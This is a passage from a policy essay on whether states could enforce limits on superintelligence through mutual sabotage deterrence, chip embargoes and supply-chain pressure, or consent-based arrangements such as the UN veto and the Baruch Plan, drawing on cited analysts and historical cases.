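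Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose an agency flags 90 percent of real attempts at recursion but also flags 10 percent of ordinary projects. If one project in 20 is a real attempt, then out of every 100 projects the agency would flag, on average, 4.5 real attempts and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two alarms in three would be false. The agency could demand stronger evidence before raising the alarm, but it would then miss more of the real attempts.

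Hendrycks and his co-authors have replied that the line is clearer than this. A comment posted on their behalf under Wildeford and Delaney's article gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. It says this would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

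The power grid is a weaker parallel than it looks. If a cyberattack blacked out half the United States, everyone would know that something serious had happened, and the only doubt would be how the American government would respond. With AI, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened at all. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that the danger comes from the race itself. Governments that feared a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to attack on poor evidence whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and agreed warnings would at least give them a step to take before attacking.

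Inspections would reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can threaten sabotage over a violation only if it can detect the violation, and to do that it needs the inspections it is demanding. It could avoid this problem by making a threat unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would regard that as blackmail.

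Espionage could also break the circle if it is good enough to support the first threats. It may be good enough while laboratories remain easy to penetrate. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute, where others could see a violation from outside. However, a line there would also hold back AI that threatens nobody.

### What sabotage would achieve

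Sabotage may also fail to stop the project, whereas in nuclear deterrence the retaliation is almost certain to succeed. Wildeford and Delaney think that a country could rebuild its data centres after an attack, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers whose training run is spoiled can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but did not stop it.

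Delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observed that a government which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may as well try. Let *V* be the value a government puts on getting superintelligence first, *C* the cost of the attempt, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If nothing else is at stake, the attempt is worthwhile whenever

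(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

If the prize is worth 100 times the cost of pursuing it, the attempt is a bad bet only if sabotage succeeds more than 99 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the expected gain is still ten times the cost. This is a problem for MAIM, because the case for it assumes an enormous prize. A government becomes harder to deter by denial the more it believes that superintelligence would bring dominance.

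Two things could change this calculation. Leaders are often averse to risk, and MIRI accepts that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them from a bet that looks good on average. A government might also get something in return for stopping, most importantly a halt by the other side. Otherwise, the saboteur would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project, which is at the top of the ladder and carries a much higher risk of escalation.

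Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. Threats tied to recursion might push it towards safer methods. The government would also have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its sites. If it carried on despite repeated attacks, other governments would know how far it meant to go and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not believe that a state expecting all this would pursue dominance whatever the consequences. Their answer is reasonable if the aim is to gain some years, but it does not show that sabotage could enforce a limit for decades against a country willing to keep rebuilding.

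The saboteur also has to be willing to act. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China could risk nuclear war even with a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile strike would be riskier. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it has deterred China from attacking the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging the data centres.

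The United States could strengthen that effect by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear lines. Hendrycks and Khoja think a hidden and fortified race would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

### Three premises and their odds

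Delaney later broke the prediction into three premises and assigned each a probability. He treated the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he noted that the roles could be reversed.

First, China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney puts the chance that it does at about 70 percent. He expects Chinese leaders to follow American progress closely, but more of the influential people in China doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence might also survive, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead.

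The second premise is that China, expecting this, would delay American AI by at least six months. The methods he lists range from cyberattacks to assassinating researchers to a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics across the United States. He thinks each is less likely than the one before. China might hold back because it feared war or expected to catch up by stealing the American models. He gives the premise a probability of about 60 percent.

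Third, the United States must give way rather than risk a world war. Delaney again puts the chance at 60 percent, reasoning that the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, although politicians may be unwilling to look weak.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Giving each premise 80 percent would yield 51 percent, and giving each 50 percent would yield about 13 percent. The three inputs are one researcher's judgements, and the result is only the chance that mutual sabotage slows AI by six months or more, which is a much weaker outcome than a lasting limit.

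Supporters of MAIM defend the first premise most firmly. According to another comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, the gap in capability between countries is what matters. If everyone expected it to stay small, there would be less reason for sabotage, but automated research could turn a short head start into a large advantage in power. Hendrycks and Khoja think analysts in the American and Chinese security services already understand this.

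Mazarr rejects the idea of a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to turn into usable power. On that view, no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each keeps up in research and disperses, hides and defends its sites. He calls this Resilient Equilibrium. It might well be calmer than MAIM, but it would do little to help enforce a limit, because a government that had hidden and defended its data centres would be harder to stop if it began prohibited development.

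Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether MAIM would be desirable. Forcing the United States to slow down could be worth some risk of war if superintelligence is almost impossible to make safe without a long pause, but avoiding escalation comes first if nuclear war is bad enough and MAIM makes it likely enough. Those who want MAIM should keep data centres remote and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside and sabotage them without missiles. Those who prefer an American lead should fortify the data centres instead.

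### What would make the balance unstable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's own researchers Barnett and Scher (2025), describes a similar world called Threat of Sabotage. Aaron Scher also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty. In this scenario, countries keep their AI weak because they expect others to interfere if it gets stronger, and they may never reach a formal agreement. Barnett and Scher think this might even be the default outcome, but they are unsure how long it could last.

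They argue that the stability of mutual sabotage depends on breakout time, the time a country needs to get secretly from a tolerated level of AI to a dangerous one. Its rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond within that time. If intelligence officers took six weeks to confirm an attempt, leaders took two weeks to decide and the sabotage took another four, the 12-week response would be fast enough to stop a project that needed six months but not one that needed two months. MIRI had warned in its earlier essay that a recursion might move too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

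Several developments could upset the balance. Leading systems now need many thousands of advanced chips, which are easy to spot and attack. If a developer could make an existing model dangerous with a little more training, rivals might have no warning. Sabotage could also get harder with each attack, because the target would learn to fix another weakness, until no methods were left.

Security also has to stay within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher want it strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the project and sabotage it. It is hard to see how a company would build a system that kept out criminals but let in Chinese intelligence. Governments may also be afraid to attempt sabotage. Most past sabotage of this kind took place in wartime, and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current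 relations between the United States and China.

Barnett and Scher's remedies are to improve monitoring and slow breakout. Countries could allow each other to monitor their sites, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. They could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could also dismantle data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. If AI that could automate research already existed, countries might have to delete it, though Barnett and Scher admit that verifying the deletion looks difficult.

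With enough of these changes, mutual sabotage would come close to the agreed halt that Barnett and Scher prefer. But nearly all of the changes need consent, and MAIM was attractive mainly because it didn't. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, since two governments that no longer feared each other might still build superintelligence carelessly for economic reasons.

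### The CNAS report and the talk of strikes

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) examines possible American intervention against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks but is less capable than superintelligence. Former White House official Jacob Stokes led the work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the US government.

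The report recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Officials would use the exercise to work through the decision in advance, and recommending it does not amount to recommending an attack. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first.

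Press accounts concentrated on the means of intervention. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's claim that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and that missiles and bombs would be the final option and "the most dangerous". Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reports that Stokes told an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese work on AGI. He also wanted Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would justify such measures, which goes further than an exercise but is still planning.

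Some accounts missed the distinction and treated strikes as the report's proposal. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* does so. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the organisation's official views. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, does the same. It calls the idea a dangerous delusion between two nuclear powers and says that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism".

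In the United States, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, also criticised the idea. He warned that a strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries, and called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in future. His remarks appear in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the South China Morning Post's story.

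The CNAS report itself gives reasons for caution about MAIM. It argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If Chinese or American leaders agree, they have less reason to risk a war over AGI. The report also allows that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case the officials in its exercise might struggle to say when they should have acted. Hendrycks and Khoja had themselves dismissed "AGI" as too empty a term to serve as the threshold for a threat of sabotage.

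They had also predicted that governments would come to accept sabotage as self-defence once they understood the stakes. The Global Times commentary, which is not Chinese policy, presents the idea as an extension of American efforts to contain China's technology and does not suggest that China might claim the same right. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. Under MAIM it would be, on the same conditions, so an American government that adopted MAIM would be inviting China to sabotage American companies whenever they came too close to superintelligence.

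## Economic and supply-chain pressure

Governments can also try to stop a nuclear-armed state by refusing to trade with it. Nuclear weapons protect a state much less from an embargo than from an attack. A threat to destroy Amsterdam because a Dutch company refused to ship a machine would be hard to believe. An embargo is also easier to undo than a missile strike if the enforcers are mistaken.

AI projects seem unusually vulnerable to economic and supply-chain pressure because they need chips that only a few companies can make. An essay in Persuasion proposes that countries in a superintelligence agreement use export controls and sanctions against anyone outside the agreement who tries to build superintelligence. These measures can fail if the target can do without what it has lost, or if it cares more about the project than about the losses.

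### Who controls the chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, dominate the design of AI chips, but Nvidia owns no chip factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Nvidia, in its 2026 filing, names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as the makers of its chips.

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating. The logic needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies produce it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The last stage, advanced packaging, joins logic and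 memory closely enough for data to move between them quickly. TSMC dominates that stage too.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and sums the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Advanced lithography scores 10,000, packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174, while cloud computing scores only 1,410. China's strength is earlier in the chain. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and gallium production scores about 9,800.

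| Stage | Who controls it in 2026 | If the United States were cut off | If China were cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | American companies, above all Nvidia | It would keep its own designers | It would rely on Huawei and other Chinese designers |
| Lithography | ASML, sole maker of EUV machines | Its factories could not expand | It already has no access to EUV, and would lose older machines and spare parts |
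| Fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all advanced logic | It would lose most of its new AI chips | It would rely on SMIC, whose chips are about half as dense |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | It would have only Micron | It would rely on CXMT and XMC, which are just starting HBM production |
| Packaging | TSMC, with close to 90 percent | It would lose most of its capacity | It would rely on less proven Chinese factories |
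| Minerals | China, for gallium and refined rare earths | It would face shortages until new refineries opened | It would lose little |

The United States therefore depends on foreign factories almost as heavily as China does, although it designs the best chips. New American factories would not soon replace Taiwan's, since more than 300 Taiwanese companies cover everything from design to testing, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The difference between the two countries' positions is political, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all look to the United States for military protection. They have already joined or complied with American restrictions on China, and nobody has organised them to restrict the United States.

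A wider break in the chip trade would also hurt China more. Epoch AI traced chips through each economy's purchases and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supplies.

### How far China can supply itself

China's best hope of withstanding an embargo is Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's own output that year should equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

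Even Huawei's output relies on foreign parts. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out by the end of 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year contain Chinese-made HBM, while half of all its chips this year use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce around one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

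Memory limits China's production of AI chips more than logic does. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei could get tens of millions of logic dies a year if it received all of them. An embargo on China would therefore depend heavily on two South Korean memory makers and one American one, and on how well customs officers could stop their memory from being smuggled.

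These comparisons with Nvidia matter for who wins a race, but they can mislead when applied to a limit on training, because a country can break the limit without matching Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equal to about 81,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the data centre would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling in about nine hours. An embargo cannot keep China below that ceiling, though it might still keep China from building superintelligence if doing so takes far more chips than China has or can make.

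The embargo would also weaken over time. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is about as much AI compute as the world had running at the end of 2025.

### Chips a state already owns

An embargo stops deliveries, but the chips already in data centres keep working. Suppose a government has one million H100-equivalents when supplies end, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. At 40 percent of peak speed, the original stock could perform about 3.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, or 3,500 times the MIRI ceiling. Three years later, 73 percent of the chips would still work, enough for about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in the same time.

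Meanwhile, better algorithms would let the project get more out of each chip. If they continued to cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, the project's effective compute would grow by a factor of 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, each year without new chips. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the project's stock grew at that rate, its effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2.5 × 3, or 7.5, each year.

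Reaching *M* times today's effective compute takes ln *M* / ln *g* years, where *g* is the yearly growth factor.

| Effective compute needed, compared with today | With supplies | After an embargo | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 100 times | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.4 years | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |

On these assumptions, an embargo roughly doubles the time remaining until the project is finished, whatever the target, so it gains little if the project is nearly done and several years if it is far off. Starting early also helps, because the stock the target keeps would be about 2.5 times larger for each year the embargo is delayed.

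The real effect could be larger, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and a chip shortage would probably slow that work too. It could also be smaller, because a determined government could take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If 72 percent of the world's stock was in the United States, the US government could have given one national project nearly three times as much compute as those companies had combined.

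Trade partners have few ways to disable chips that a country already owns. They could withhold spare parts and software updates, which would raise the failure rate. They could turn the chips off only through sabotage or a remote switch-off that the owner had agreed to in advance.

Chips that a state rents abroad are the exception, since the host country can cut off access. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

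On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department acted against this arrangement with a new rule. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million points on the performance scale used in American chip controls, or roughly 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences for sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. The rule applies to new sales, so by itself it does not stop Chinese companies from using the chips they already rent.

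### Four uses of economic pressure

Economic pressure had its clearest success against a nuclear-armed state in 1956. Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier, began bombing Egypt on 31 October in a joint operation with France and Israel, after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Holders of pounds rushed to sell, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars to keep the pound at its fixed price of $2.80. It lost about $280 million in November. The American government, which opposed the attack, refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or to make up for lost Middle Eastern oil until Britain agreed to leave.

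Britain stopped fighting on 6 November and had withdrawn its troops by 22 December. The IMF made $1.3 billion available once Britain had promised to withdraw. Opposition at home and at the United Nations also weighed on the British cabinet, so money was not the only cause. But France, which had arranged an IMF credit of $262.5 million in October, was under less financial pressure and wanted to fight on.

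Russia has withstood large-scale sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and banned exports of advanced technology. In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by little more than 1 percent, then grew by around 4 percent in each of the next two years, helped by military spending. India and China bought the oil that Europe stopped buying, and China became Russia's main source of advanced chips. Sanctions made the war more expensive, but Russia was still fighting it at the end of 2025.

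American chip controls on China had a narrower aim, which was to deny its armed forces advanced computing. Officials did not ask China to stop anything in return for lifting them. The Commerce Department introduced the controls in October 2022. A year later it extended them to weaker chips, more manufacturing equipment and more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The controls have kept China short of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, if exported in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Yet the best Chinese models are still only months behind American ones.

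The American government has also been reluctant to enforce its own controls. President Trump was asked why officials had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

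China showed in 2025 how much harm such a quarrel could do. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. China refines 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, but carmakers could not finish cars without them. This fits Akimitsu's analysis. Buyers can easily absorb a higher price for an input that makes up so little of the final cost, but they cannot make up for a halt in supply.

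In October China announced wider controls that would have covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and an export ban on critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. The United States reduced tariffs and paused several national security measures, according to NDTV Profit's *China, US Still To Agree On Rare Earth Deal Weeks After Talks*. China suspended the October controls but kept those from April. Both governments have since extended the truce, but only until 10 January 2027.

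| Target | What it had to give up | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | A limited and unpopular military operation | No other lender with enough dollars | Ceasefire in a week, withdrawal in under two months |
| Russia, since 2022 | A war its leaders treated as vital | Trade with China, India and others | Still fighting after nearly four years |
| China, since 2022 | Nothing specific | Smuggling, foreign data centres, Huawei | Fewer chips, but models only months behind |
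| United States, 2025 | Some tariffs and technology restrictions | New mines and refineries, years away | Partial retreat in about seven months |

Britain and the United States gave way when they faced a shortage that would hurt within weeks or months, had no other source, and could end the shortage with a concession they could accept. Russia had other customers and was being asked to accept defeat. The amount of money involved was a poor guide to the outcome, since pressure over $170 million of rare earths had more effect on the United States than the freezing of $300 billion of reserves had on Russia.

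A demand to give up superintelligence would be closer to Russia's case than to Britain's, at least for a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. Such a government would have few alternative sources of chips, which favours the enforcer, but the chips it already had would delay the harm. Pressure would work best early, before the government had built up its stock of chips or convinced itself that superintelligence was close.

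The target can also retaliate. If other countries cut China off from chips, it could stop exporting rare earths and gallium to them. Each side would then have a reason to build the supplies it lacked. Akimitsu found that mineral refining is much more concentrated than mineral deposits, so other countries could reduce China's hold by building refineries. According to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025), the new supplies Trump had arranged with other countries would take years to arrive. Huawei and SMIC are likewise trying to build China's own chip supply, so using a choke point may work less well the second time.

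### Middle powers against superpowers

If the United States and China both defied a limit, other countries would have to apply the pressure. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues proposed in 2025 that middle powers, the countries too weak to compete for superintelligence, form a coalition to deter any state from building it. They argue that a middle power's usual alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner will respect its independence.

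The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. They would also agree in advance on the penalties for each kind of AI research conducted outside an agreed inspection system. As a country's work became more dangerous, the coalition would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation. For the most dangerous work, members would recognise a right to use force in self-defence. All members would act together so the target could not single out one of them for retaliation.

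The coalition would grow by putting countries that stay outside at a disadvantage. A superpower that joined could help isolate its rival, so each has a reason to join first. In a related claim about its own proposal, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud access can restrain countries that never join.

The entry conditions do not guarantee that control. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce about 30 percent of world output but have about 9 percent of the world's population. Adding India would raise their population share well above 20 percent, but India has nuclear weapons and AI plans of its own. A coalition could also meet the conditions without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and would then have little to withhold from an AI project.

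These three countries would also be hard to recruit against the United States. Taiwan relies on American arms and possible American intervention to deter a Chinese invasion. American troops defend South Korea, and the Netherlands is a member of NATO. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, and ASML makes the light source, a crucial part of its EUV machines, in California. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips to Nvidia, it would risk losing both American protection and its largest market.

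Washington could break the coalition without punishing every member. It could offer one an exemption from tariffs, or hint to another that its defence guarantee was in doubt, and each defection would make it harder for the rest to stay. The coalition could threaten defectors with heavy penalties, but to deter Taiwan or South Korea, these would have to frighten them more than losing American protection. China has less military leverage over these countries, apart from the threat to Taiwan, but it could withhold rare earths and access to its market.

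Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks countries such as Japan and South Korea should help the United States beat China while bargaining for a share of the benefits. For a government that mainly fears being left behind, helping the United States looks safer than joining an embargo against its own ally. The coalition makes sense only for governments convinced that superintelligence would end their independence, or kill their people, whoever built it. Most of these countries would have American support for a coalition against China, which could build on existing controls.

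### Whether an embargo could start a war

Severe economic pressure has provoked an attack before. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He seems to have meant to let some oil through, but the officials who controlled the frozen money refused to release it, and by August shipments had stopped. Britain and the Dutch colonial government in the East Indies joined in. Japan had bought roughly 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had stocks for perhaps two years. On 26 November Washington asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and its forces then seized the oilfields of the East Indies.

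Japan's leaders did not expect to defeat the United States outright, but they would not accept the American terms, and they thought their chances would get worse with every month that the navy burned fuel it could not replace. An embargo on a nuclear-armed state could likewise leave it with shrinking supplies and a demand it would not accept.

The danger is smaller with chips than with oil. Computers do not use up their chips, and a country short of AI chips can still feed its people and fuel its armed forces, so its leaders would have more time. They would also have less to gain from conquest. If China captured TSMC's factories, it would still need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers to run them. If the factories were destroyed, the United States would keep its much larger installed stock of chips.

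A full embargo on energy, food and finance would be much more like the 1941 embargo on Japan, and the coalition proposal ends with something close to a full embargo. Giving up superintelligence is such a large demand that milder measures may not be enough, which is a problem for anyone relying on economic pressure. A nuclear-armed government could also retaliate more destructively than Japan could.

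More recent experience is somewhat reassuring. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, and Russia has lost access to much of its foreign reserves. Both have made nuclear threats, but neither has started a war against the countries that imposed the sanctions. But both could trade with China, and neither thought a rival's embargo was about to deny it the most powerful technology ever built.

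## Limits only by consent of the strongest

Force, sabotage and embargoes may all fail against a nuclear-armed state. One long-standing view of international security is that such a state will keep to a limit only while its leaders prefer that to breaking it. To coerce a government, others have to make refusing worse for it than obeying. A government that can destroy its coercers can keep increasing the danger to them until they decide that stopping its AI project is not worth risking their cities.

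Taken literally, this argument is too strong. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in October 1962, but it still removed its missiles from Cuba under an American naval blockade and the threat of an invasion. In return, President Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev accepted this deal because he preferred it to the risk of war. A more careful version of the argument is that others can make a limit more attractive or defiance less so, but the great power makes the final choice. In this version, threats and embargoes are ways of getting its consent.

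### Why the Security Council has a veto

The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 wrote this idea into its Charter. The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force against a country, but Article 27 lets any of its five permanent members veto the decision. A permanent member must abstain when the Council votes to recommend a peaceful settlement of a dispute it is party to, but it can veto sanctions or force against itself.

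Smaller countries objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China defended it in a joint statement on 7 June, which the United Nations reprints in its record of Council practice. They argued that the permanent members would carry the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and that nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had not agreed to.

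American officials had their own reasons for wanting a veto. A congressional study on GovInfo describes their long search for a voting rule that could override at least one permanent member of the Security Council. They gave up because the administration would not let the Council order American forces into an unknown future war without American consent, and because they doubted that Congress would give up so much authority. The veto therefore protects a great power from having to fight a war that others have chosen, as well as from becoming a target.

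Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the argument that limits on the strongest states require their consent is older than nuclear weapons. Enforcement against a country with a huge army and industry already seemed to mean another world war.

### The Baruch Plan

A year later the American government proposed an exception to the veto for nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security. Once the system worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

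In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted penalties as immediate and certain as possible, and no veto to protect offenders. His main reason was speed, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

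The Acheson-Lilienthal report, on which Baruch based his plan, deliberately left out enforcement. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the officials and scientists who wrote it did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. They saw the system as an alarm that would give other countries time to respond. In an example recounted in the GovInfo study, one of them imagined a country called Ruritania whose soldiers throw out the authority's staff and seize a nuclear plant. Ruritania would still need about a year to make a bomb, and the other members would use that time to go to war with it, bombing the plant first. The group unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties, apparently because it thought them unworkable in the political conditions of the time.

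The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered by proposing an agreement to ban the production and use of nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Only the United States had any stocks. The sociologist Shils writes in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* that Gromyko then rejected the American proposals on 24 July, "either as a whole or in separate parts". Gromyko also wanted each state to punish violations on its own territory, so the Soviet government would have been responsible for punishing its own violations.

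Some American allies doubted that removing the veto would achieve much. General McNaughton of Canada told the commission that military sanctions against a great power would mean "absolute war", whether that power resisted by fighting or by casting a veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". A man interviewed in *Atomic Power*, a New Zealand newspaper article from January 1947 now in Papers Past, held a similar view. He thought the discovery of a secret bomb plant would begin the war. He had heard Baruch's staff say that removing the veto would make it easier to gather a coalition, but he expected there would be very little time to do so.

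Baruch then tried a compromise. Governments would agree in advance on penalties for offences they could foresee and define, and no government could veto them later. The Security Council would deal with all other offences under its usual rules. A great power would consent once, before it knew whether it would be the offender. Shils reports that the French and Canadian delegates were unimpressed. On 30 December the commission adopted its report, with the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, as Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune.

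By July 1947 the delegates had agreed that no government should have a veto over the control agency's daily work. They still disagreed about punishment, according to The Press' *Atomic Energy Control* (1947). The MIRI draft treaty would require less of its two founding members than the delegates had already accepted, since either member could block even an inspection.

The veto was probably not the only reason the plan failed. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The United States, the strongest power, also had reservations. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

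If the Soviet Union had accepted Baruch's clause and later built a bomb in breach of it, other governments would have had legal authority to attack, but they would still have had to fight the Soviet army. The clause might have helped with weaker penalties, such as a trade embargo, because reluctant countries could no longer have cited the lack of a Security Council decision as a reason to stay out.

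### Iklé and the unequal treaty

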